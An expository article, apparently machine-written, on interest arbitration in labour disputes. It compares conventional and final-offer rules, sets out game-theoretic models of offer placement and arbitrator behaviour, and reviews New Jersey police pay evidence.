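# Arbitration rules for settling conflicting claims about what is fair

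## What arbitration decides, and the two main rules

In arbitration, a neutral third party, the arbitrator, hears both sides of a dispute and makes a decision that binds them. Businesses use it to settle contract disputes, and governments use it for disputes over tariffs. In interest arbitration, a form used in labour relations, the arbitrator sets the terms of a new agreement between an employer and a union. It is the usual last resort in North America for police officers, firefighters and other public employees who are legally barred from striking.

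In 2001 the detention officers of Pottawattamie County, Iowa, asked for a pay rise of 9.5 percent, the county offered 6.0 percent, and the arbitrator chose the county's figure. According to AELE, whose law library summarises public-safety cases, the county's offer was higher than those of comparable counties and higher than the rise it had given its other employees. These comparisons are a good argument for the offer if fair pay means pay in line with similar workers nearby, but they do little to persuade someone who thinks fair pay should make up for past inflation or reflect the danger of the work. Two people could therefore agree on all the figures and still disagree about what rise is fair.

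Dworkin (1977), in *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise*, recounts a dispute that shows the rival standards more clearly. In 1971 the University of Alberta and its staff association agreed on a 4.5 percent pay rise, matching that year's increase in the cost of living, on condition that the university's provincial grant came close to the forecast. The grant fell short, the university cut its offer to 3.14 percent, and an arbitrator chose the university's position. A year later the association asked for 5.3 percent, again matching the increase in the cost of living, against an offer of 4 percent, and this time the association won. The standard that prevailed was the university's ability to pay in the first year and the cost of living in the second, and no further fact about prices or grants would have shown which standard was right.

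One arbitrator, writing in *Arbitration of Interest Disputes*, reports having rarely seen a major dispute over the facts. The parties disagreed about which standards to apply to the facts, and the arbitrator says that without this disagreement there would be no arbitration of new contracts. A *fairness claim* is a party's demand together with the standard of fairness that the party says justifies it. An interest arbitrator faces two fairness claims, often both sincere, and has to produce one set of terms.

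### How it differs from mediation, courts and grievance cases

A mediator also works with two deadlocked parties but cannot impose an agreement. *Dispute Resolution Procedures for Municipal Employees* (Bauer and Kava, 2003), a guide to Wisconsin law, describes the mediator as a catalyst, with the parties making every decision about the final agreement. Fact-finding goes a step further, since a neutral person reviews both positions and issues written recommendations. Either side may reject these recommendations, whereas an arbitrator's ruling is binding.

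A court's ruling is also binding, but a judge decides what existing law or an existing contract already gives each side. Labour arbitrators do similar work when a worker complains that the employer has broken the current agreement. The Illinois Labor Relations Board calls this grievance arbitration and defines it as a dispute over the interpretation or application of that agreement. In interest arbitration there is no text to interpret, because the parties have failed to agree on one. This was the main objection of Canada's Task Force on Labour Relations in 1968. It thought it reasonable to hold two parties to an agreement they had signed, but much more serious to impose one on them without their consent.

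Arbitration is also private and typically cheaper, faster and less formal than litigation, and arbitrators tend to be experts in the subject, while judges are usually generalists (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2021, *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*).

### Why the law imposes it

When a union and a private employer cannot agree, the workers can strike or the employer can lock them out, and the mounting losses push both sides to settle without a third party. Legislatures have been reluctant to allow strikes and lockouts that would leave a town without police or fire crews. The C.D. Howe Institute (2024) links the spread of interest arbitration in Canada to the extension of bargaining rights to the broader public sector, where stoppages threatened services that people considered essential. Bauer and Kava describe Wisconsin's arrangement as an exchange in which municipal employees gave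 up all or most of the right to strike and received a procedure guaranteed to end any deadlock. Around 30 American states had binding arbitration for at least some public employees by 2000, according to Kong and colleagues.

That a strike ban needs some substitute does not show that the substitute must be arbitration. Downie (1979), in *The Behavioural, Economic and Institutional Effects of Compulsory Interest Arbitration*, went through the alternatives for the Economic Council of Canada and found serious trouble with each:

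- Court orders against strikes depend on obedience. Montreal's transit workers defied one in 1974; the court fined their union $50,000, and the strike still ran for more than a month.
- Government seizure of the enterprise favours whichever side is content with present conditions, and legislatures have neither the time nor the wish to write pay agreements.
- In a "statutory strike" the employees keep working for reduced wages while the employer forfeits part of its revenue, so that both feel the pressure of a strike and the public does not. Bus drivers in Miami tried a voluntary version in 1960, and it broke down when passengers began tipping the drivers.

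Arbitration was the only remaining procedure that was simple to run and certain to finish. Downie's conclusion carries some extra weight because he preferred the right to strike for all but the most essential employees.

The law can also leave the choice to the union. Under a Canadian statute of 1967, each federal public-service union had to choose, before negotiations began, between binding arbitration and the right to strike for that round.

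### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In *conventional arbitration* the arbitrator may impose any award. The two sides first negotiate, often with a mediator's help. If they cannot agree, each presents its evidence and proposes a settlement, and the arbitrator writes the terms. Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, points out that the terms may match one proposal or differ from both, and in principle an award can fall outside the range between them.

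How far the proposals influence the award is a separate matter, and much of the theory of arbitration turns on it. Call the settlement that the arbitrator would think right from the facts alone the *appropriate award*, *c*. Let *a* be the employer's proposal and *b* the union's. One model that Armstrong reviews has the arbitrator ignore the proposals, so that the award is simply *c*. Another has the arbitrator compromise among all three figures:

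award = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (*a* + *b*)/2

The arbitrator gives the facts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives the midpoint of the two proposals the remaining weight, 1 − *w*.

In *final-offer arbitration* each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. The arbitrator presumably picks whichever lies closer to the appropriate award. Since everything depends on the offers, the procedure needs a way of making them final. The one that Bauer and Kava set out for most of Wisconsin's municipal employees, as the law stood in 2003, ran as follows. A party that wanted arbitration filed a petition with the state's employment relations commission and attached a preliminary offer on every disputed issue. The other side had 14 days to answer with its own. The commission then investigated whether the two were truly deadlocked, and it could not close the investigation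 until it was satisfied that neither side, knowing the other's offer, wished to amend its own. After that a party could change its offer only with its opponent's consent. The arbitrator selected one offer, and its terms went into the new contract. (The state has since narrowed the field: a 2025 analysis by the Wisconsin Legislative Reference Bureau lists certain public safety and municipal transit employees as the groups who may bargain over wages, hours and conditions of employment.)

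Because a contract usually covers more than pay, the final-offer rule has two versions. Under *whole-package* selection, the arbitrator chooses one side's offer on everything. Under *issue-by-issue* selection, the arbitrator chooses between the two offers on each item separately. Suppose a police union demands a 5 percent rise and the right of senior officers to choose their shifts, while the city offers 2 percent and refuses the shift rule. Under issue-by-issue selection, an arbitrator who thinks 4.5 percent appropriate and the shift rule unworkable can choose the union's pay offer and reject the shift rule. Under whole-package selection, the same arbitrator must accept either a pay rise that is too low or a shift rule that will not work.

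Whole-package selection pushes each party to make every item in its offer reasonable, because one unreasonable item can cause the whole offer to be rejected. The drawback is that the arbitrator may have to adopt terms that no neutral person would have written. Issue-by-issue selection avoids this, but Downie observes that it lets the arbitrator put together a compromise, which brings back some of what the final-offer rule was supposed to remove. States have used both methods. Wisconsin used whole packages for most groups. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 80*, part of the state's administrative code, has the panel adopt one party's final offer on each economic issue, and *Decision-Making in Interest Arbitration* describes Iowa's procedure as a series of timed steps from mediation through fact-finding to issue-by-issue selection.

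### Stevens's case for the final-offer rule

For a long time, the prevailing opinion in American industrial relations was that interest arbitration was incompatible with genuine bargaining. Critics pointed to two effects. The *chilling effect* is the tendency of parties to concede less in negotiation because they expect an arbitrator to decide. The *narcotic effect* is the tendency of parties that have used arbitration once to use it again. In the classic statement of this second complaint, Willard Wirtz, the US Secretary of Labor, called arbitration an "easy and habit-forming release" from hard bargaining in 1964. Writers have not always distinguished the two terms. Some treat the share of all negotiations that end in an award as a sign of the narcotic effect, although a high share could equally come from different parties each arbitrating once. Downie measures the chilling effect by how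 many issues the parties leave unresolved and how far apart they remain on them.

The economist Carl Stevens answered the critics in a 1966 article, *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* He thought that it could be, under a different rule. His argument starts from the suspicion that conventional arbitrators split the difference. If the appropriate award is 5 percent, the employer offers 3, the union demands 7, and the arbitrator gives equal weight to the facts and to the midpoint, the compromise formula gives an award of 5. If the union raises its demand to 11, the midpoint moves to 7 and the award to 6, so the union gains a point by exaggerating. If it instead lowers its demand to 5, the midpoint falls to 4 and the award to 4.5. Every extra point demanded adds a quarter of a point to the award, however extreme the demand already is. The employer has the same incentive in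 the other direction, so both sides will hold back concessions, which is the chilling effect.

Under the final-offer rule, exaggeration can lose the case. If the appropriate award is again 5 and the employer offers 3, a union that demands 11 is six points away while the employer is two points away, so the award is 3. A union that asks for 6 is only one point away and gets 6. Neither side knows the appropriate award in advance, so each has to guess it and risks ending up with the other's offer in full. Stevens called the rule "a technique for imposing a cost of disagreement", and he expected it to press the parties to agree, as a strike does elsewhere. Each side would move towards what it thought a neutral person would find reasonable, the remaining gap would look small beside the risk, and the parties would settle. Dworkin called the rule a "self-destruct mechanism", meaning that it succeeds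 when hardly anyone uses it.

The *contract zone* is the range of settlements that both parties prefer to arbitration. Suppose that a city and a union both expect an arbitrator to award a 5 percent raise, and that each would give up half a point of pay to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a hearing. The union then prefers any settlement above 4.5 percent to arbitration, and the city prefers any below 5.5 percent, so the zone runs from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. If each fears a final-offer hearing enough to give up a whole point, the zone widens to between 4 and 6 percent, and there are more possible settlements.

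The zone can also disappear. The union might expect 7 percent from the arbitrator and the city 4, perhaps because each judges fairness in its own favour. If each side would give up half a point to avoid the risk of arbitration, the union will accept nothing below 6.5 and the city will pay nothing above 4.5, so they will go to arbitration, each confident of winning.

Stevens's argument therefore depends on what the parties believe about the arbitrator and how much they fear losing. It also assumes that arbitrators choose the nearer offer each time, which critics soon questioned. The awards at the University of Alberta went to the university, then to the association, then to the university again. The economist Gene Swimmer took this as a sign that arbitrators, who could no longer compromise within a case, were compromising between years. Dworkin replied that the more reasonable offer could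 have won each time, and three awards are too few to show who was right.

The broader evidence on settlement is mixed. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) reports much higher settlement rates under final-offer than under conventional arbitration. *Final-offer arbitration and public-safety employees* (Lipsky and Barocci, 1977) reports that the Massachusetts law probably led to more impasses in police and fire bargaining. Kong and colleagues estimate that the choice between the two rules affects settlement less than Stevens conjectured.

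Part of the disagreement is theoretical, about where two careful parties would place their final offers and whether those offers would ever meet. The rest is empirical. Police pay, baseball salaries and laboratory bargaining provide evidence on whether arbitrators follow the facts or the offers, and on whether the prospect of a ruling discourages agreement. The bargaining histories of police and firefighters can show whether parties fall into the habit of using arbitration, and disputes over medical bills provide evidence on how the final-offer rule works across very large numbers of cases. A newer question is whether such a rule could settle a dispute between two AI agents that have each committed in advance to accept only what their own standard of fairness allows.

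## How the final-offer rule shapes the two demands

Stevens expected the final-offer rule to draw the two offers together, and it does in the special case where both sides know which settlement the arbitrator thinks is right. Suppose that settlement is 4 percent. If the employer offers 3.5, the union can win by asking for 4.49. The employer can then win by offering 3.52, the union by asking for 4.47, and so on until both name 4. Conventional arbitration would have produced 4 as well. The economist Vincent Crawford proved this equivalence in 1979. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2018) calls his work the first theoretical model of the rule.

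Parties seldom know an arbitrator's view so exactly. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, independently worked out where careful parties would place their offers if they could only estimate how likely the arbitrator was to consider each possible award appropriate. They found that the offers stay well apart.

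### Where the two offers settle

As before, *a* is the employer's offer, *b* the union's and *c* the appropriate award. Neither side knows *c*, but both hold the same beliefs about it. F(*t*) is the probability that *c* lies below *t*, and f(*t*) is the density at *t*, the rate at which F rises there. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average award, which the union wants to be high and the employer wants to be low.

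The arbitrator takes the nearer offer, so the case turns on the midpoint, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2. The employer wins whenever *c* falls below *m*, and the average award is

*a* × F(*m*) + *b* × [1 − F(*m*)]

Now let the union ask for 0.01 more. It gains 0.01 in every case that it still wins, which is worth 0.01 × [1 − F(*m*)] on average. But the midpoint has moved up by 0.005, so the union now loses the cases in which *c* lies in that thin strip. These have probability 0.005 × f(*m*), and each one costs the union the whole gap, *b* − *a*. At the best demand the gain equals the loss:

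1 − F(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)/2

The same reasoning for the employer gives

F(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(*m*) must equal 1 − F(*m*), and both are one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the distribution, the point that *c* is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Putting one half back into either equation gives the gap:

*b* − *a* = 1/f(*m*)

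This pair of offers is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own offer.

In a normal distribution the density at the centre is 1 divided by √(2π) standard deviations, so the gap between the two demands is √(2π), or about 2.51, standard deviations. If the parties expect an award of 4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the employer offers about 3.37 percent and the union asks for about 4.63. Given the employer's offer, the union cannot do better. Asking for half a point more cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 31 percent and lowers the average award from 4 to 3.91 percent. Asking for half a point less raises its chance of winning to 69 percent, but the average award still falls to 3.89 percent.

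The parties' offers are further apart when they know less about the arbitrator. For example, increasing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 point moves the offers out to 2.75 and 5.25.

At these distances the arbitrator's own figure falls between the two offers about 79 percent of the time, and the rule then forces a choice between an award the arbitrator thinks too low and one the arbitrator thinks too high. Brams and Merrill found that the offers lie two or more standard deviations apart for most common distributions, not only the normal. If the parties think every figure from 3 to 5 percent equally likely, the employer offers 3 and the union asks for 5, the most extreme awards the arbitrator could favour. Brams and Merrill concluded that the rule may not achieve its declared purpose.

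### When no pair of offers is stable

The two equations guarantee only that neither side gains from a small change in its offer. A side might still gain from a large change, and Brams and Merrill worked out when that happens. Nakamura (中村, 1996) restates their theorem in *最終ダブルオファー仲裁の均衡戦略について*, a Japanese paper on double-offer arbitration. If an equilibrium in fixed offers exists, it is the pair derived above. It exists exactly when neither side gains by switching to any other offer on its own side of the median. For the union, whenever a new demand shifts the midpoint by *k*, up or down, the chance of *c* exceeding *m* + *k* must be no greater than 1/(2 + 4 × f(*m*) × *k*). The employer's condition is the mirror image, and the normal distribution meets both conditions.

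The gap formula can fail when the parties' beliefs about the arbitrator's preferred award have two separate peaks, which is quite plausible when people disagree about standards. Suppose the arbitrator is equally likely to go by the employer's ability to pay, which points to about 3 percent, or by the cost of living, which points to about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around each figure. The median is 4, but the arbitrator is unlikely to prefer a figure near 4, and the density there is only about 0.044. The formula then gives a difference of almost 23 points, with the employer proposing a pay cut of 7.4 percent and the union demanding a rise of 15.4. Against that employer, the union could lower its demand by 4 points, to 11.4. The midpoint would fall to 2, below almost any figure the arbitrator might prefer, and the union would win 99.7 percent of the time.

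These offers are therefore not an equilibrium, and no other pair of fixed offers could be one. The parties gain by making their offers more extreme, because so little probability lies between the peaks that this barely lowers their chances of winning. Then one side gains by jumping back to capture both peaks. In such games each side does best by choosing its offer at random with certain odds, and Brams and Merrill derived conditions for an equilibrium of this kind in one particular case. In a dispute about which standard applies, this weakens the hope that the rule will make demands informative.

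Rabow (1985), in *Response to “Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration”*, objected that the rule is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator, and suggested that arbitrators may have ways of conducting a case that bring this about. This is a fair point about the scope of the result, since everything above assumes that the arbitrator has a fixed idea of a proper award before seeing the offers.

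### When one side fears losing more

Real parties usually dislike risk. A union leader who comes home with nothing may lose the next election, and a city may be unable to finance an unexpectedly large award. In Armstrong's numerical example, management and labour both expect the arbitrator's preferred pay change to average zero, with a standard deviation of $100. If both were risk-neutral, management would propose a $125 cut and labour a $125 raise. If both are risk-averse enough to consider a coin toss between winning and losing $100 no better than a certain loss of about $43, the offers shrink to a $63 cut and a $63 raise. Each side would also accept a certain loss of up to $19 to avoid the hearing, so the contract zone runs from −$19 to $19.

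If the standard deviation doubles to $200, the same equations put the offers at about $90 on either side of zero and widen the contract zone to about $36 on either side. Farber's trade-off is that uncertainty about the arbitrator gives the parties more room to settle but also pushes their final offers further apart. A legislature that uses uncertainty to encourage settlement should therefore expect more extreme awards when negotiation fails.

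Farber also shows that when the parties differ in their fear of risk, the more risk-averse side submits the more reasonable offer and so is more likely to win. If the standard deviation is again $100 and management tolerates twice as much risk as labour, labour asks for a raise of only about $45, while management proposes a cut of about $97. The arbitrator picks labour's offer about 60 percent of the time, but the average award is still a cut of about $11, because the raise when labour wins is much smaller than the cut when it loses. Negotiated settlements also tend to favour management, since the contract zone runs from a cut of about $36 to roughly no change. A high win rate for unions is therefore poor evidence that the procedure favours them.

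Wittman (1986), in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, proved more generally that when one side becomes more risk-averse, both offers move away from that side's interests. The proof covers disputes over several issues and allows the parties to hold different beliefs about the arbitrator.

Risk aversion also gives a simple explanation for settlement. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (2007) attributes the high settlement rate in baseball to the risk aversion of at least one side, but other factors probably matter too. Bazerman and Farber used estimated models of arbitrators to calculate contract zones for parties who share the same expectations, and the zones were larger under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. If zone size alone determined settlement, conventional arbitration should produce more settlements, but it appears to produce fewer.

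### Compromise awards and the discount for extreme demands

Under the compromise formula for conventional arbitration, a party gains by exaggerating its demand, however extreme it already is. If the arbitrator puts a weight of 0.3 on the midpoint of the offers, each extra point the union demands adds 0.15 points to the award, with no risk of losing the case to offset the gain. Armstrong proved that with any fixed weights of this kind the offers diverge without limit, however risk-averse the parties are. Under the final-offer rule, the gap between the offers is wide but stops growing at 2.51 standard deviations.

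Unions do not demand raises of 400 percent, so arbitrators must discount extreme demands, or the parties must think they do. Arbitrators could do this by putting less weight on the offers when they are far apart. Farber and Bazerman propose such a model in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, using the gap between the offers as a measure of their quality. Close offers suggest that the parties, who know the workplace, roughly agree on what is right, so the arbitrator follows them. When the offers are far apart, they give little guidance, so the arbitrator relies on the facts instead.

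The discount makes sense, but it does not restrain the parties. Armstrong showed that offers from risk-neutral parties still diverge without limit under it. Suppose the two offers are equally far from the expected appropriate award, one on each side. The midpoint then equals that expected award, so the union loses nothing if the arbitrator shifts weight from the midpoint to the appropriate award. A higher demand still raises the midpoint, so the union gains as long as the midpoint keeps any weight.

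To hold demands down, the arbitrator has to penalise the side that makes an unreasonable one. Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, describes an arbitrator who splits the difference between reasonable offers and ignores or punishes unreasonable ones. Both parties would then always submit reasonable offers, and every award would land near the middle. Someone who had only the records would see an arbitrator compromising mechanically, because the arbitrator would never need to carry out the punishment that keeps the offers reasonable. This is a serious difficulty for any study that estimates the weight from past awards, including those of police pay in New Jersey.

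### An arbitrator who learns from the offers

In Farber's model, the arbitrator already knows what is right and so has no reason to give the offers any weight. Gibbons argues that the offers deserve weight because they reveal some of what the parties know about the workplace but the arbitrator does not.

In his model the appropriate award depends on the true state of the employment relationship, which nobody observes exactly. Information about it comes from three sources: public facts such as inflation and recent settlements nearby, private knowledge that the employer and the union share, and the arbitrator's own inquiry. Each source has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written *h*, *p* and *q* respectively. The best estimate from several sources is their average, weighted by precision.

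Suppose the public facts point to 4 percent with a precision of 1, and the parties' private knowledge points to 5 percent with a precision of 4. The parties' estimate is then (1 × 4 + 4 × 5)/5 = 4.8 percent, with a precision of 5. In the equilibrium that Gibbons derives for final-offer arbitration, they place their offers at equal distances from this estimate, here at about 3.43 and 6.17 percent. The arbitrator cannot observe the private knowledge but can work out the parties' estimate from the midpoint of the offers. The arbitrator's own inquiry points to 4.2 percent with a precision of 1, and combining it with the parties' estimate gives (5 × 4.8 + 1 × 4.2)/6 = 4.7 percent. The employer's offer is slightly closer to 4.7, so the award is 3.43 percent.

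The arbitrator ends up using the same weighted average as before, and now the weight on the midpoint has a meaning:

weight on the midpoint = (*h* + *p*)/(*h* + *p* + *q*)

The weight the arbitrator gives the offers falls when the arbitrator's inquiry is good and the parties have little private knowledge. It tends to be high when the offers are close together, because well-informed parties can better predict the arbitrator's findings and so place their offers closer. Farber and Bazerman's correlation between close offers and influential offers would then appear in the data even if closeness itself had no effect on the weight.

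Each party would like to mislead the arbitrator, and a higher demand from the union does raise the arbitrator's estimate. But it also raises the midpoint between the two offers, so on balance the arbitrator in effect chooses the employer's offer whenever the inquiry's result alone falls below that midpoint. As in Farber's model, a higher demand gives the union more if it wins but makes winning less likely.

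Under conventional arbitration, the arbitrator never has to adopt either side's offer, so an offer matters only if it changes what the arbitrator believes. Gibbons found one equilibrium in which the parties say anything and the arbitrator ignores them. He also found equilibria in which the offers reveal everything. The arbitrator knows how far each side's offer would normally be from its honest estimate, and so can work out what each offer implies about the facts. If the two implied claims agree, the arbitrator believes them. If they disagree, the arbitrator compares both with the inquiry's result and sides heavily with the party whose claim looks more reasonable. This threat discourages misleading offers, as the final-offer rule does explicitly. In the example, the arbitrator could then award exactly 4.7, so in this model conventional arbitration gives the arbitrator information as good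 as under the final-offer rule and produces better awards.

That conclusion assumes that all three people are very sophisticated and that exaggeration costs nothing. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) drops the second assumption. In its model, a party that claims more than the truth has to pay for experts and documents to make the claim plausible, and the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration. If the two sides have cost factors of 1 and 4, their claims end up 0.5 apart under conventional arbitration and 0.4 apart under final offers. If their cost factors are equal, the gap is the same under both procedures. The arbitrator works out the truth under both procedures, but under final offers has to choose between two exaggerated claims, so the award is always inaccurate. Fluet and Gabuthy prefer conventional arbitration when accuracy matters a great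 deal or when the two sides are about equally good at exaggerating.

Both of these models assume that the employer and the union share the same private knowledge. In Samuelson's (1991) *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information*, each side has private knowledge of its own. He concludes that final-offer awards then reflect the merits only crudely, though the procedure is likely to cost less than one designed to draw out everything the parties know. Kong and colleagues used New Jersey's 1996 change of rule to estimate how much information real offers convey under each rule.

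### Rules meant to close the gap

The offers depend on whether the arbitrator chooses between whole packages or decides each issue separately. Powers extends the Brams and Merrill model to two money issues that both sides value equally, with an arbitrator who chooses the package at the shorter straight-line distance from the pair of awards the arbitrator considers appropriate. If the issues are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, each offer lies 1.25 standard deviations from the mean under issue-by-issue selection and 1.09 under whole-package selection. Powers takes this as an answer to Stevens, who had warned that whole packages could produce unworkable awards. But when one issue is much easier to predict than the other, whole-package selection makes the demand on the predictable issue more extreme. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points, the whole-package offers lie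 about 1.13 points from the mean on both issues, whereas separate selection gives 0.63 on the predictable issue and 1.88 on the other.

Armstrong considers raising the stakes by awarding twice the nearer offer minus the farther one. For risk-neutral parties, this shrinks the gap between the offers to a third. In the example of 4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the offers become 3.79 and 4.21. But a winning union still receives 2 × 4.21 − 3.79 = 4.63, the same as under the ordinary rule, so the gamble is unchanged even though the offers look more reasonable.

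In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill proposed *combined arbitration*. If the award the arbitrator considers appropriate lies between the two offers, or if the offers meet or cross, the arbitrator chooses the offer nearer to that award. Otherwise the arbitrator imposes the award itself. With offers of 3.37 and 4.63, the union gets 4.63 if the arbitrator considers 4.2 appropriate, and 5 if the arbitrator considers 5 appropriate.

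Under this rule the union gains less from a high demand than under the ordinary rule. Raising the demand helps only when *c* lies between the midpoint and the demand, because when *c* is above the demand the award is *c* whatever the union asks. At a demand of 4.63 the chance of this is about 39 percent, compared with a 50 percent chance of benefiting under the ordinary rule, while the risk of asking for more is unchanged. The union therefore does better by lowering its demand. The same holds at every distance from the median if the density of *c* is highest at the median, so the offers converge there. Brams and Merrill proved this for continuous, symmetric distributions with a single peak; for asymmetric distributions, or parties with different beliefs, they had to look for other solutions. Armstrong notes that the contract zone shrinks to a single point when the offers converge. That may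 not matter, since two parties who name the same figure have in effect agreed.

*Double-offer arbitration* asks each side for two numbers, a demand and an estimate of the appropriate award. Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1992), in *Intrinsic Gap and Final-Double-Offer Arbitration*, designed an early version for parties who do not know each other's estimates. Nakamura, who could not find equilibrium strategies under it, proposed a revised rule. If the two demands meet or cross, the award is their average, and the same applies to the two estimates. Otherwise each side receives a score, and the side with the lower score wins its demand. The union's score is

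α × (demand − estimate) + (1 − α) × (estimate − *c*)

and the employer's is the mirror image. The arbitrator announces α, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. When α is below one half, a more moderate estimate always lowers a party's score, and it costs nothing because the winner receives the demand. Both sides therefore move their estimates to the median, where they meet and end the case. With α at 0.4 in the example, the demands are 3.06 and 4.94, further apart than under the ordinary rule, but both estimates are 4 and so is the award. With α above one half the scheme reduces to ordinary final-offer arbitration.

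Zeng (2003), in *An amendment to final-offer arbitration*, borrowed from the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. The nearer offer wins, and the loser's offer determines the size of the award. Armstrong gives the simplest form:

award = 2 × *c* − (the offer farther from *c*)

Suppose *c* is 4, the employer offers 3.4 and the union asks for 5. The employer's offer is nearer to *c*, so the award is 8 − 5 = 3, as far below 4 as the union's demand was above it. If the union had asked for 4.8, it would still have lost but received 3.2. If it had asked for 4.5, it would have won and received 8 − 3.4 = 4.6. Lowering its demand makes the union more likely to win and increases what it receives if it loses. It doesn't reduce what the union receives if it wins, because that depends on the employer's offer. Each side therefore has reason to keep conceding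 until the offers meet. The formula alone does not stop them there, and Armstrong concluded that the offers would cross. After that, the formula gives absurd results. With *c* at 4, a union that asked for 0 against an employer offering 5 would receive 8. A usable version of the rule has to close the case as soon as the offers meet.

As of 2004, Armstrong knew of no place that had adopted these proposals, but Iowa had long used a more modest variant, which Gibbons describes. A fact-finder first recommends a settlement. If the parties reject it, an arbitrator from the same pool as the fact-finder may choose either side's final offer or the fact-finder's figure. The recommendation gives both sides a good indication of what the arbitrator will think. According to the gap formula, this should bring their offers closer together, and according to Farber's trade-off, it should also make them less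 afraid of a hearing.

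## Police pay in New Jersey: how arbitrators decide and how losers respond

For almost two decades, arbitrators from a single panel in New Jersey decided police and fire disputes under both conventional and final-offer arbitration, which makes the state's records a good test of these models. In 1968 New Jersey gave its public employees the right to bargain collectively but not to strike, and negotiations often continued long after a town had closed its annual budget. In May 1977 the legislature passed the Fire and Police Arbitration Act so that negotiations would end on time. The act required bargaining to begin at least 120 days before a contract expired, and parties without an agreement 60 days before expiry had to start formal arbitration. They could use conventional arbitration if both wanted it. Otherwise the law required final-offer arbitration, with all the economic issues in one package.

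The act required arbitrators to consider the public interest, pay and conditions in comparable jobs, the officers' total compensation, the financial effect on the town, the cost of living and continuity of employment. It did not rank these standards, so each arbitrator had to decide how much weight to give ability to pay and the cost of living, which the University of Alberta and its staff had also disagreed about.

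Conventional arbitration became the default on 10 January 1996, and the parties could use another procedure only by agreement. The New Jersey Public Employment Relations Commission (2012), which runs the system, describes a further amendment, in force from 1 January 2011, that capped awards at 2 percent and sped up hearings and appeals. The cap limited the total annual increase in base salary and, according to Rofsky's *New Jersey Interest Arbitration Reform* (2012), covered contracts expiring between January 2011 and March 2014. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L.2014, Chapter 11* (2014) temporarily renewed it that June. Scarinci Lawyer's *New Jersey’s Arbitration Interest Cap Set to Expire* warned local governments that the cap would soon end, and it lapsed after 2017. Conventional arbitration remained the default throughout.

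While the cap applied, an arbitrator could not award a union more than 2 percent, even if it had a good case for 4. The New Jersey Office of the Governor's press release for the renewal, *Governor Christie Signs Bipartisan Interest Arbitration Reform To Continue Controlling Property Taxes* (2014), credits the reform with holding the average police raise to 1.86 percent over three years. It does not separate the effect of the cap from the state of town budgets in those years.

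### Why unions won most of the early cases

For *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) collected the written reports of police pay cases from the first three years of the 1977 act. All the offers and awards are expressed as percentage increases in total compensation.

| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-offer cases | 123 | 92 | 109 |
| Average employer offer | 5.01 | 6.51 | 5.70 |
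| Average union offer | 7.14 | 8.29 | 8.54 |
| Share of cases the union won | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| Average final-offer award (standard deviation) | 6.63 (1.19) | 7.57 (1.48) | 8.10 (1.41) |
| Conventional cases | 47 | 20 | 32 |
| Average conventional award (standard deviation) | 6.55 (2.23) | 8.59 (2.32) | 8.26 (2.14) |

Some observers took the unions' record as a sign that arbitrators were biased. Ashenfelter and Bloom replied that win rates also depend on where the parties place their offers, and they used conventional cases to separate the two influences. Arbitrators in those cases can impose any award, so their awards may show directly what they think appropriate. In 1980 these awards averaged 8.26 percent. If arbitrators in final-offer cases had the same range of views, the employer should have won whenever the arbitrator's preferred figure fell below the midpoint of the two offers, which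 averaged 7.12 percent. In a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the conventional awards, this happens about 30 percent of the time. Employers actually won 27 percent of cases. The same calculation gives 30 percent for 1979, when they won 35 percent, and 42 percent for 1978, when they won 32 percent.

Ashenfelter and Bloom did this more exactly. They estimated the average award that final-offer arbitrators considered appropriate, using only how the employers' win rate changed with the midpoint between the two offers. Their estimate for 1980 was 8.27 percent, almost identical to the average conventional award. With their basic test, they could not distinguish the views of final-offer and conventional arbitrators in any of the three years. They sometimes could after adding local conditions to the model, which they attributed to small samples.

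The unions therefore seem to have won because they asked for little. In 1980 the average union demand was 0.28 points above the average conventional award, while the average employer offer was 2.56 points below it. In 1979 unions asked for less on average than arbitrators awarded when they were free to choose any figure. Ashenfelter and Bloom suggest that union negotiators either underestimated what arbitrators would allow or feared losing more than employers did, in which case Farber's model also predicts more union wins. They add that the unions gave up some pay for this safety, since final-offer awards varied less than conventional ones but were lower on average. The awards varied less in every year, but the lower average depends mostly on 1979, and in 1978 final-offer awards were slightly higher.

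Ashenfelter and Bloom's test has two weaknesses as evidence of impartiality. It compares the same panel of arbitrators under two rules, so it would not detect a bias toward unions that was equal under both. Both parties also had to consent to conventional arbitration, and disputes in which they could agree to it may have differed from the rest. The 1978 results are a further problem, because unions that asked for more won more often that year. Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute this to early confusion over whether a state limit on municipal spending applied to police salaries.

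In *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers*, Bloom found that arbitrated salaries in New Jersey were not significantly higher or lower than negotiated ones, despite the unions' record of victories. This makes it hard to argue that unions gained by going to a hearing. Arbitrators may still have favoured unions in general, since towns that expected generous awards would have agreed to generous settlements too.

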